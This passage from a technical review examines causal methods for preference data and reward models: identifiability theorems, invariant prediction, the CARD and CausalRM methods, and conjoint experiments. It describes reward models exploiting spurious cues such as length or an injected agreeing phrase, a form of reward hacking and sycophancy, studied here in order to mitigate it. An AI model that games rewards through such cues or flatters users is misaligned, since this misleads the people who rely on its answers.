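| Bing and colleagues | General influences, linear mixing | Several factors held constant at once | As few as 2⌈log₂ d⌉ | Order and scale |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear influences with normal noise, general mixing | Any sufficiently varied changes | 8 for two linked factors, 54 for five | Mixing with the surrounding set |
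| Lee and colleagues | Both linear | Several factors held constant at once, targets unknown | About log d, plus an unchanged pool | Order and scale |

The theorems in the table that need only a few pools assume linear mixing, and most of them also require perfect control over some factors. Nobody has shown that text or its embedding is a linear mixture of factors such as correctness and tone.

### Invariant prediction with measured factors

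Researchers who have measured the factors can look for the ones that predict the labels in the same way in every environment. If the responses differ between environments but the annotators' way of choosing does not, the choice rates given all the true causes must be the same in every environment. Jonas Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction in 2016, as Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) recount in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*. The method tests every set of factors, keeps the sets whose predictions are stable, and returns the factors that all of these sets share. The true set of causes should be among those it keeps, so any factor they all share should be a cause. The method can miss causes, but it limits the chance of a false discovery.

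In the two-factor example, the correct response was longer in 90% of pairs. Suppose the same annotators also judge responses from a second system, and the correct response is longer in 60% of those pairs.

| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response is longer | 90% | 60% |
| Correct response wins | 93% | 87% |
| Longer response wins | 88% | 67% |
| Correct response wins when it is longer | 95% | 95% |
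| Correct response wins when it is shorter | 75% | 75% |

The correct response's win rate changes from 93% to 87% between environments when we account only for correctness, and the longer response's win rate changes from 88% to 67% when we account only for length. The rates are stable only when we account for both factors, so we conclude that correctness and length both cause the labels, which is true of these annotators.

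If annotators instead pick the correct response 90% of the time, whatever its length, it wins at that rate in both pools, while the longer response wins 82% of the time in the first and 58% in the second. Correctness alone gives a stable rate, so there is no reason to call length a cause, even though the longer response usually wins in both pools.

The result depends on how researchers code the labels. If they record whether response A won and assign the positions at random, A wins half the time in both pools. Predicting 50% without using any factor is then stable across the pools, so the method keeps the empty set of factors and returns no causes. To avoid this, researchers can record whether the correct response won and test whether its win rate depends on length, then record whether the longer response won and test whether its win rate depends on correctness.

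They also need enough data. The difference between 93% and 87% is only about 1.4 standard errors with 100 comparisons from each pool, but about 4.5 with 1,000.

### When invariance gives the wrong answer

If researchers leave out a cause, a factor correlated with it can look invariant. Suppose annotators choose the response with more worked examples 90% of the time and ignore both correctness and length. In both pools, the longer response has more examples in 80% of pairs, whether or not it is correct, so it wins 74% of the time in each pool. The correct response wins 69% of the time in the first pool and 55% in the second, but this difference disappears once we account for length. A researcher who hadn't counted the examples would conclude that length is a cause, although padding a response would not change anyone's choice. Data from a third system that padded its responses without adding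 examples would reveal the mistake.

Even when researchers measure every cause, a stable set can contain the wrong factors. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two direct causes, one of which depends on an earlier variable. If no environment changes that dependence, the earlier variable can replace that direct cause and still give stable predictions. More environments don't help unless at least one of them changes the dependence. With a single environment, every set of factors is trivially stable.

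The original method of Peters and colleagues can also fail to detect instability. Suppose a numerical rating equals accuracy plus noise, and length equals accuracy plus separate noise. In one environment, accuracy has a variance of 1 and the noise in length has a variance of 4. In the other, these values are swapped. The best slope for predicting the rating from length is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so length is not a stable predictor. But the method fits one slope, 0.5, to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in both environments, which they do. It therefore accepts length alone as well as accuracy alone, and because these two sets share no factor, it returns nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fitting each environment separately and comparing both the slopes and the sizes of the errors.

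Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a representation of the raw input for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. It doesn't need a list of factors, which makes it attractive for text. However, Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't generally recover the true causes, even in linear problems. Its training procedure is also a heuristic whose results can depend on the starting point and settings.

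### What could count as an environment in preference data

The most obvious environments are different systems for generating responses. Developers could also vary the instructions given to one system, the kinds of prompts or the language of the conversation. The theorems depend on which mechanisms differ between environments, and knowing the name of a data source isn't enough to tell.

A new language model probably changes many factors at once, without our knowing which, and leaves the links between them in place. This fits the assumptions of Ng and colleagues best, but their theorem needs many environments. If each of PRISM's 21 language models counted as a separate environment, there would be enough for three factors that are all linked, which need 18 environments, but not for four, which need 33. The models would also have to differ in sufficiently varied ways, but language models tend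 to be similar.

Different annotator pools are less useful here. If two groups judge the same responses, the texts have the same distribution in both, so comparing the texts doesn't help identify the factors. Invariant prediction doesn't apply either, because the groups differ in the mechanism it assumes is constant. Theorems specific to reward models use differences between annotators in another way.

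Annotators' standards can also shift when researchers meant to change only the responses. Suppose annotators ignore length but become tired or careless before they judge the second pool, so they pick the correct response 93% of the time in the first pool and 87% in the second. These totals match the example above, so a researcher who saw only the totals might blame length. Splitting the pairs by length would show that the rate fell equally for both types. No set of factors would then give stable predictions, which would be a warning that the annotators had changed. Having the same people judge a random mixture of responses from both systems would prevent the problem.

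Perfect interventions are difficult for most factors. Developers can control word count quite closely, but if a strict word target also reduces accuracy other than through length, the intervention has changed two mechanisms. Setting correctness independently of prompt difficulty is harder still, since a system can't answer every hard question correctly on request. Instructions to be more or less polite will usually produce soft interventions, so politeness could stay mixed with the factors that influence it.

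Text also fits the assumptions about the mixing function poorly. The general theorems assume that factors are continuous and that the mixing function turns them smoothly and invertibly into data. But a response is a sequence of discrete words, so its embedding can take only discrete values. Correctness may have only two values, in which case the derivatives in the proof above don't exist. The theorems might still hold approximately for embeddings of long responses, but we can't tell from them how good the approximation would be.

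The randomness of language models is another difficulty. A system can express the same accuracy, length and politeness in many wordings, so these factors don't determine the text. We could treat the choice of wording as additional factors, but the theorems would then require those factors to change too. And if two systems express politeness differently, the cancellation at the start of the proof fails.

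### Tests on real systems

Testing whether a method recovers hidden factors requires data for which researchers know the true factors, and such data are rare outside simulations. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel, an optical device in which a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs shines through two rotating polarisers towards a camera. The five hidden factors are the brightness of each colour and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set these factors themselves, so they could compare a method's results with the true values.

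Gamella and colleagues first tested a method by Simon Buchholz and colleagues that uses several environments. The method assumes linear influences with normally distributed noise among the factors, and a mixing function without randomness. Gamella's team followed its assumptions about the factors and interventions and collected 60,000 images, 10,000 per environment. They then replaced the real images with ones from a simulator that always produced the same image for the same settings. The average correlation between the recovered and true factors, where 1 is perfect, was 0.891 with simulated images but 0.285 with real ones. On real data, the method also produced very different graphs of influences when they restarted it from different random values.

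They concluded that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process, such as lamp flicker and sensor errors. The images contained the necessary information, because an ordinary model trained on the true settings could recover all five factors. The wording of a response also varies at random, so this failure is a serious concern for applying such methods to text.

Two other methods also failed, though noise was probably not the main reason. One compares different measurements of the same scene and recovered the colours but not the polariser angles. The other, CITRIS, uses sequences labelled with the factor that changed at each step. Its average score for matching the factors was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, where 1 would be perfect. Gamella and colleagues could not determine exactly why CITRIS failed. They also point out that they chose how the factors influence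 one another, so the experiment tests only the assumptions about mixing. A method that passed might still fail on a more complicated system.

Researchers still do much of this testing on simulated data. *CausalVerse* (2025) introduced a large set of realistic simulated images and videos because real datasets lack records of their true causal factors. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) used that set for the same reason. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.95 with the true factors on synthetic data. It used real data only to test forecasting, and a representation can be useful for forecasting without matching the true factors.

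Methods based on invariance have had more success with the light tunnel, but their task was easier because they received measured variables and aimed to predict. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trained classifiers on two environments and tested them on a third. Its method was more accurate than the alternatives whichever environment the researchers held out. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) formed 1,378 pairs from 53 environments and used cross-validation to decide how far to adjust an ordinary regression towards a causal solution. Cross-validation chose some adjustment for 857 pairs (62%) and none for the rest.

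## Reward models that come with identifiability theorems

The theorems in the previous section concern hidden factors in general. Two papers prove related theorems about reward models, and each also trains and tests a model. Both aim for a reward that ignores unwanted factors, such as length, and keeps everything else that matters to annotators. Developers can also pursue this goal without recovering hidden factors, by naming an unwanted factor and penalising the reward model for depending on it.

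### Penalties for a named factor

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the property that such penalties aim for. Let X(z) be the text that would exist if the factor Z had the value z and its other causes stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

This is stricter than requiring that Z not be a score cause, because Z can affect the text in several ways. In one of the paper's examples, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed product review, which other customers find more helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail too, even if detail is useful everywhere.

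Nobody observes the text that would have existed had Z been different, so Veitch and colleagues look for a consequence of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. Which consequence applies depends on how the data arose. If the text influences the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, then an invariant model's scores are independent of Z. If the label influences the text instead, the scores are independent of Z only among examples with the same label. The second condition can also apply when Z and the label are linked because of how researchers selected the examples.

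Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turned these conditions into penalties for reward models. They sort responses into bins by the unwanted factor, such as length, and train with

loss = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. The unconditional version of the penalty compares all responses, while the conditional version compares preferred responses with preferred ones and rejected responses with rejected ones.

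In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, 92.7% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 responses. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

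Veitch and colleagues' theory suggests a reason for the difference. The researchers used the label to decide where to insert the phrase, so the label influenced the text. Suppose an ideal reward model ignores the phrase and gives every preferred response 2 points and every rejected one 0. Responses with the phrase then average 1.6 points and those without it average 0.4, so the unconditional penalty penalizes the ideal model. The conditional penalty doesn't, because the phrase makes no difference to the score within either group. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a verbal habit, but it doesn't test whether the penalty stops a model from flattering users who are wrong, because the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt and the phrase was therefore true.

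The conditional penalty isn't always better than the unconditional one. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify IMDB film reviews, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The conditional penalty cut the average size of their bias measure from 18.2 to 6.2, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional penalty cut the bias only to 11.7 but raised accuracy to 88%. But in a test by Veitch and colleagues on data where the label influenced the text, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

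Both papers acknowledge that even the right penalty enforces only a necessary condition. A reward model could raise scores for extra length on some prompts and lower them on others, and still give long and short responses the same distribution of scores.

A larger problem arises when the unwanted factor is correlated with quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive responses, which are also longer. In the two-factor example, 90% of the longer responses are correct and 90% of the shorter ones are incorrect. Strict independence between score and length would require scores to have the same distribution in both groups. If the score depends only on correctness and length, correct, longer responses must then score the same as incorrect, shorter ones. The remaining 10% of each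 group must also match, so correct, shorter responses score the same as incorrect, longer ones. Annotators compare exactly these pairs, so the model would predict 50% for every choice.

Developers avoid this outcome by choosing a moderate λ, which means deciding how much quality to give up to reduce dependence on length. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much if the part of the text that Z doesn't affect is still correlated with Z. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida's method, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, finds the neurons in a trained reward model that correlate strongly with predefined biases and suppresses their signals. It could have a similar problem, because neurons that correlate with length may also carry information about quality.

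### Recovering the factors that are independent of a surrogate

Ng and colleagues try to recover the wanted factors first and then train the reward model on those alone. Their first theorem assumes that researchers have a surrogate S, a measured stand-in for the unwanted attribute, such as word count or the presence of a phrase. It also assumes that an invertible mixing function turns the latent factors into text, and it allows the factors to influence one another. Ng and colleagues define the wanted factors as those that are independent of S.

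Under the theorem's assumptions, the wanted factors are identifiable as a group, up to an invertible transformation. The recovered factors might still mix accuracy with politeness, but they would keep all the information in the wanted group and include none from the unwanted group. The main assumption is that S affects the unwanted factors strongly enough that any event that depends on them has different probabilities for at least two values of S.

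The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rival account also fits the distribution of texts and surrogates, and its wanted factors are independent of S. The probability that these factors fall in any given region is then the same for every value of S. If they depended partly on the true unwanted factors, then whether they fall in some region would also depend on the unwanted factors. By assumption, the probability of that event would change with S, which contradicts the independence.

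Earlier work by Kong and colleagues needed at least 2n + 1 values of S for n unwanted factors, and Ng and colleagues state that their theorem needs only two. But with two values the assumption is very demanding. Suppose accuracy is normally distributed whatever the value of S, and length is normal with mean 0 when S = 0 and mean 1 when S = 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Now replace accuracy with

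accuracy* = accuracy + (length − ½)²

The quantity length − ½ has mean −½ in one case and ½ in the other, so its square has the same distribution in both. The new factor is therefore independent of S, and anyone who knows it and the length can recover the original accuracy. Both accounts fit the data, although accuracy* depends on length.

The theorem doesn't apply to this example because the theorem's assumption fails. The probability that length falls between −0.5 and 1.5 is 62% for both values of S, even though this event depends on length. A third value of S that moved the mean length to 2 would lower the probability to 30% and rule out this particular rival. A surrogate with many values, such as word count, is therefore more promising than one that records only whether a phrase is present.

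The theorem counts a factor as wanted only if it is independent of S, and observing more values of S doesn't change that. If S is length and correct responses tend to be longer, the theorem places correctness in the unwanted group. A method that satisfied the theorem perfectly would then discard correctness, along with any other quality correlated with length. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the system a random word target for each response and using the target as S. Correctness would then be independent of S, as long as the target didn't affect accuracy.

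### Training and testing CARD

Ng and colleagues call their method CARD, for causal reward disentanglement. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a text into a list of factors and a decoder tries to rebuild the text from them. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(factors given the text ‖ factors given S) + λ · HSIC(wanted factors, S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The KL term makes the encoder's output agree with a model of how the factors vary with S. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the dependence between the wanted factors and the surrogate. In a second stage, a reward model takes only the wanted factors as input and learns from the preference labels in the usual way.

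The training procedure matches the theorem fairly well, since S appears in the loss and the wanted factors have to be independent of S. In theory, the first two loss terms are enough with unlimited data and a flexible model. Ng and colleagues added the third because it helped with limited data.

They first tested CARD on synthetic data with known factors, using 20,000 examples for each of two values of S. They measured how well the learned wanted factors predicted the true ones and vice versa, and averaged the two results. The mean R² was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. They attribute the shortfall to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

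The text experiments used two datasets with artificial correlations. In the first, users asked a question and suggested an answer. When the suggestion was correct, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability. When it was wrong, they added the phrase to the rejected response with 20% probability. In the second dataset, the model had to classify shoe reviews as positive or negative. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers varied both correlations at test time and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

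| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy, injected phrase | Worst-case accuracy, review concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Penalty of Wang and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The standard model did much worse than guessing on some of the review tests, which suggests that it had learned to treat colour and size as signs of sentiment. CARD avoided this, but it beat random scores by only 14 and 11 points. This small margin is probably due in part to a weak base model, since all the models in the comparison relied on BERT, a small language model from 2018. In the phrase experiment, CARD always scored within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the injected phrase, so where CARD scored 0.63, even that model scored at most about 0.68.

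The text experiments also don't satisfy the theorem's definition of wanted factors. If correct and incorrect suggestions were equally common in the first dataset, 80% of the responses with the phrase gave the correct answer, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depended on the surrogate, and so did sentiment in the second dataset. Perfectly recovering the factors independent of S would have removed correctness and sentiment, which the reward model needed. CARD may have worked because its training enforced independence only approximately. The results are evidence that the method can reduce reliance on a known phrase or concept, but they don't show that it recovered the factors described in the theorem.

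In another test on the reviews, Ng and colleagues trained reward models on different groups of factors. Worst-case accuracy was 0.60 with the wanted factors, 0.53 with the unwanted ones and 0.55 with both. Adding the unwanted factors to the wanted ones made the model less robust, as one would expect if the unwanted group contained the misleading concept.

### Factors that all annotators use

The second theorem doesn't need a surrogate, but it assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus noise, and that different annotators use different subsets of the factors. For example, if one annotator responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. Under these assumptions, the factors shared by all annotators are identifiable as a group, again up to an invertible transformation.

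The proof depends on choosing an account in which annotators use as few factors as possible. Suppose the first annotator's reward is 2 · correctness + length, and the second's is 2 · correctness + politeness. An alternative account might replace correctness with the mixture m = correctness + length. The first annotator's reward would become 2m − length, which still uses two factors. The second's would become 2m − 2 · length + politeness, which uses three factors instead of two, and this extra factor rules out the alternative.

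This no longer works if the second annotator also likes length. A reward of 2 · correctness + length + politeness becomes 2m − length + politeness, and both versions use three factors. Correctness and length are now both in the shared group, and the theorem cannot separate them. Ng and colleagues can therefore conclude that the shared factors are the wanted ones only if they also assume that every annotator uses every wanted factor and that no unwanted factor is common to all annotators.

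Both conditions depend on whether a weight is exactly zero, not on its sign. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs, while most favour lists. Formatting would still count as a shared factor and remain in the reward, because someone who dislikes lists still responds to them. For formatting to be excluded, at least one annotator would have to be indifferent to it. Correctness would also stop being a shared factor if a single annotator ignored it.

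The theorem also requires at least as many annotators with sufficiently different weights as factors. It assumes that each annotator's reward is measured as a noisy number rather than inferred from choices between two responses. The proof also assumes that we know how many factors each annotator uses and how many they all share. Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the surrogate case, so they provide no evidence about how well the second approach would work with real annotators.

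### The theorem behind CausalRM

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, requires neither a named bias nor records of who gave each label. It splits a language model's embedding h into a "causal" part zᶜ of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part zⁿᶜ of 512 numbers. A linear output computes the reward from zᶜ alone. The training loss is

loss = L_pref + 0.001 · KLᶜ + 0.001 · L_rec + 0.001 · KLⁿᶜ − 0.05 · L_adv

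L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss for rewards computed from zᶜ. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. L_rec is the error in rebuilding h from both parts together, so it penalizes the loss of information. L_adv is the preference loss of an adversary, a second linear output that predicts the labels from zⁿᶜ. The adversary is trained to reduce L_adv, while the rest of the model is trained to increase it by removing information about the labels from zⁿᶜ.

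The theorem in the paper's appendix, Theorem H.2, describes a different situation. An invertible function mixes reward-relevant factors zᶜ and spurious factors zⁿᶜ into the observed representation. The data come from several environments that differ only in how the spurious factors arise, and the reward depends on zᶜ in the same way in all of them. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- The environments vary enough, in the same sense as in Ng and colleagues' first theorem.
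- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The true zᶜ is a minimal sufficient summary for predicting the reward, and the learned representation is also sufficient.

Under these assumptions, the learned representation is an invertible transformation of the true zᶜ. The first two assumptions imply that it contains nothing from the spurious factors, by much the same argument as in Ng and colleagues' proof. The third implies that it keeps all the information relevant to the reward.

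The loss contains no environment variable, so it does not enforce the second assumption. Training on one pool of labels could produce a representation whose distribution changes whenever the response generator changes. By contrast, invariant risk minimisation compares environments in its loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds training environments with different strengths of spurious correlation because that method depends on the variation. The CausalRM paper mentions controlled changes across environments only as a direction for future work.

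Even with suitable environments, the theorem would identify a "causal" summary that need not separate the causes of the reward. A minimal sufficient summary keeps only what is needed to predict the reward. If the reward is 2.02 · correctness + 0.92 · length plus noise, knowing correctness and length separately adds nothing to knowing their weighted sum. The true zᶜ is then a single number, the expected reward, which comparisons alone can identify up to a shift for each prompt. This number includes the contribution of length, because these annotators respond to length.

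### Where a predictive but spurious factor goes

The adversary can't distinguish factors that caused the labels from factors that were only correlated with them. In the earlier example, annotators choose the correct response 90% of the time and ignore length. The correct response is longer in 90% of pairs, so the longer response wins 82% of the time. Length is spurious here in the sense that it doesn't cause the labels, and an ideal version of CausalRM would put it in zⁿᶜ.

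If length were in zⁿᶜ, the adversary could use it to reduce its loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.47. The total loss subtracts 0.05 times the adversary's loss, so the total would rise by about 0.011. Training therefore pushes length out of zⁿᶜ. The reconstruction term pushes it into zᶜ, because the embedding contains information about length and zᶜ is the only other place to keep it. The preference term can also push length into zᶜ, since having it there improves the predictions if length is easier to read from the embedding than correctness.

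The KL term on zᶜ only weakly counteracts this. The model could also discard length and accept a larger reconstruction error, or store it in zⁿᶜ in a form that a linear adversary can't decode. Nothing in the loss ensures either outcome. Spurious factors can stay in zⁿᶜ without a penalty only if they don't help predict the labels, and a reward model would gain little accuracy from using those anyway.

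In the paper's experiments, the adversary did help. Without it, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.1 points on the original test set and 4.1 points on problems from other sources, and the model's scores varied more with length. The theorem can't explain this improvement because it doesn't include an adversary. Since the whole language model is trainable, the adversary may change the embedding itself and make simple cues harder to use anywhere. Researchers could investigate this by measuring how well each part predicts a known spurious factor before and after training.

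### What the CausalRM experiments measure

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* compares CausalRM with a standard reward model on mathematics and on ordinary dialogue, where the training data came from HH-RLHF. The table shows average results.

| Test | Standard model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 70.1% |
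| Label accuracy, mathematics, other sources | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Label accuracy, dialogue, same source | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Label accuracy, dialogue, other sources | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy with an injected phrase, dialogue, same source | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Accuracy with an injected phrase, dialogue, other sources | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Changing a correct final answer to a wrong one lowers the score | 65.0% | 86.1% |
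| Changing a wrong final answer to the correct one raises the score | 63.7% | 86.6% |

CausalRM improves ordinary accuracy by a modest 1.7 to 2.6 points, which is more than the variation between training runs. The improvement also carried over to language models trained on the rewards. On mathematics problems from the same source, a model trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model. CausalRM is therefore useful, but a reward model can become more accurate without separating causal factors from spurious ones.

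The injected-phrase test is more informative. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to preferred responses with a probability of 80% and to rejected ones with a probability of 20%. If they did this independently for each response, the preferred response had the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one did. At test time, they added it to either kind of response with a probability of 30%. On data from the same source, training with the injected phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points relative to training on clean data, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. The invariance penalty of Wang and colleagues reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for CausalRM, even though the penalty was given the phrase.

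The phrase predicted the labels very well, so the loss might have pushed it into zᶜ, but CausalRM evidently didn't rely on it much. However, the phrase was sometimes missing or attached to the wrong response, so the model could still use the other features correctly. The test can't show what would happen if a spurious factor always accompanied the true cause.

The length test is harder to interpret. The researchers grouped the preferred mathematics solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the invariance penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, a method that uses separate outputs for quality and length. The other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual length bias. All the preferred solutions were correct, so differences in correctness can't explain the variation. But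 longer solutions probably belonged to harder problems, and comparisons don't determine how scores should differ between prompts. Some of the variation could therefore reflect arbitrary shifts in score between problems rather than an effect of length.

The answer edits are the most direct test of what causes the score. The researchers took solutions from seven mathematics datasets and replaced only the final boxed answer. For each dataset, they changed 100 correct answers to wrong ones and 100 wrong answers to correct ones. CausalRM's score moved in the right direction in about 86% of cases, compared with about 64% for the standard model. Each edit also creates a mismatch between the working and the answer, which could itself lower the score. But changing a wrong answer to the correct one usually raised the score, so the mismatch can't explain the changes in both directions.

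These edits provide evidence that the final answer affects CausalRM's score, whether or not Theorem H.2 applies. They also reveal differences between models that label accuracy does not. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the embedding into a single part, predicted the labels for mathematics problems from the same source almost as accurately as the standard model (66.1% compared with 67.9%). Yet its score fell in only 29.1% of the cases where an edit made a correct answer wrong.

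## Randomised experiments on what people prefer

All the methods so far depend on responses that some system happened to write, in which features such as correctness and length may rarely vary independently. Researchers can instead run a conjoint experiment, in which they assign the features at random and ask people to choose between the resulting options. Marketing researchers have used these experiments since the early 1970s to find out which product features buyers want, and political scientists now use them to study opinions on candidates and policies.

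Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, worked out which causal effects such experiments identify. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans each chose six times between two hypothetical presidential candidates. Each candidate's description, or profile, listed eight attributes, such as religion, profession and income, with randomly drawn values. The respondents saw at most 3,732 of the 186,624 possible profiles. An experiment of this size can show how much each attribute matters on average, but not how people react to every profile.

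### The average marginal component effect

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else in the comparison. For the length of a response, it is

AMCE = Σ p(a, b) · E[ Y(long, a, b) − Y(short, a, b) ]

Y is 1 if a person would choose the response and 0 otherwise, a is the response's other attributes, and b is all the attributes of the competing response. E averages over people, and the sum averages over combinations of a and b, with weights p(a, b) that the researcher chooses. This version includes competitors that differ in other factors, while Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's version, described earlier, compares only responses that match in every other factor.

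Nobody observes the same person's choice under both lengths, so Hainmueller and colleagues need three assumptions. First, a person's choice between two profiles must not depend on the other comparisons they see. Second, it must not depend on which profile appears on which side. Third, the researcher must draw the attributes at random, and every combination in the formula must have some chance of occurring. Researchers can partly test the first two, for example by comparing people's first choices with their later ones. The second can fail for AI responses, since Arena's voters favoured the response on the left, but randomising the sides balances out this tendency.

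Random assignment removes both confounding and correlation between attributes. If developers randomise who sees which comparison, experts and other people see the same mixture of responses on average, which gives unconfoundedness. If they also randomise which attributes go together, long responses are correct as often as short ones and every relevant combination occurs, which gives positivity. Shuffling existing pairs among annotators would remove the confounding, but correct responses would still tend to be longer.

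When the attributes are independent, long and short responses have the same mix of a and b, and the formula reduces to a difference between two observed win rates:

AMCE = E[ Y | long ] − E[ Y | short ]

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains that an ordinary linear regression on the attributes estimates the same number, even if the attributes interact in people's preferences.

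### Randomising correctness and length

In the original two-factor pool, the longer response won 88% of the time and the shorter one 12%, a gap of 76 points. Suppose researchers instead choose at random which response in each pair is correct and, independently, which is longer. The correct response is then longer in half the pairs, as with the second system in the original example, so the same annotators again choose the longer response 60% of the time and the correct one 85%. Being longer therefore has an effect of 20 points (60% minus 40%), and being correct an effect of 70 points (85% minus 15%).

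The effects of correctness and length account for the whole 76-point gap in the original pool. Longer responses were correct 90% of the time and shorter ones 10%, a difference of 80 percentage points. Correctness has a 70-point effect, so this difference contributes 0.8 × 70 = 56 points. Length contributes the other 20.

With 100 comparisons, the estimated effect of length would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 about 3. Detecting an effect of 5 points with 80% power would take about 3,100 comparisons. Molitor and colleagues provide confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results, so researchers can stop collecting data as soon as the estimates are precise enough. In their tests, stopping early often reduced the average sample size by more than a quarter.

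### An average that depends on its weights

In this experiment, exactly one response in each pair is correct. If the researchers instead drew each response's correctness separately, some pairs would contain two correct or two incorrect responses. Only length would separate the responses in those pairs, so with weights of 2.02 for correctness and 0.92 for length, the longer one would win 72% of the time and the gap would be 43 points instead of 20. The average effect of length therefore depends on how common such pairs are.

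| How researchers set correctness | Pairs that differ only in length | Effect of being longer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one response is correct | 0% | 20 points |
| Each response is correct with probability 50% | 50% | 32 points |
| Each response is correct with probability 90% | 82% | 39 points |

The annotators have the same tastes in every row. If researchers also drew each response's length separately, half of the pairs would have equal lengths, and the 32 points in the middle row would become 16. An effect measured this way is hard to interpret unless we know the mix of comparisons used to measure it. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that researchers can reweight their results to a different mix, such as the combinations of attributes found among real politicians, if the experiment covered every combination in that mix. For a reward model, a sensible mix would be the responses it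 will rank.

Researchers can also use the pairs with matching correctness to determine whether length helps correct responses more than incorrect ones, which the original pool left unclear. They can compare how often the longer response wins when both responses are correct with how often it wins when both are incorrect.

An AMCE of zero doesn't mean that an attribute has no effect. If half the annotators like lists and the other half dislike them equally strongly, the AMCE of lists is zero, although lists affect everyone's choices. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, therefore test whether an attribute matters in any way. They compute a statistic that captures the attribute's main effect and its interactions with other attributes. Then they redraw the attribute many times from the distribution used in the experiment, keeping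 the choices and the other attributes fixed, and recompute the statistic each time. If the attribute is irrelevant, the real statistic should look like the redrawn ones. With B redraws, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of redrawn statistics at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

This test is valid even if the model behind the statistic is wrong, though with a poor model it may miss real effects. Ham and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which 1,396 Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants. The original analysis had found little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans, but the new test showed that respondents distinguished between Mexican and European immigrants.

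The AMCE also combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose greater length makes 60% of annotators 10 points less likely to choose a response and the other 40% 30 points more likely. The AMCE is then 6 points in favour of length, although most annotators prefer the shorter response. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE as a meaningful aggregate of individual preferences. It is, but finding out what the majority prefers requires a different measure.

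### What people infer from an attribute

Researchers control which attributes people see, but not what people infer from them. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a question information equivalent if each person would hold the same beliefs about the scenario's background features after reading either one. If the versions are not equivalent, the experiment still measures the effect of showing an attribute, but that effect may come from a belief about something else.

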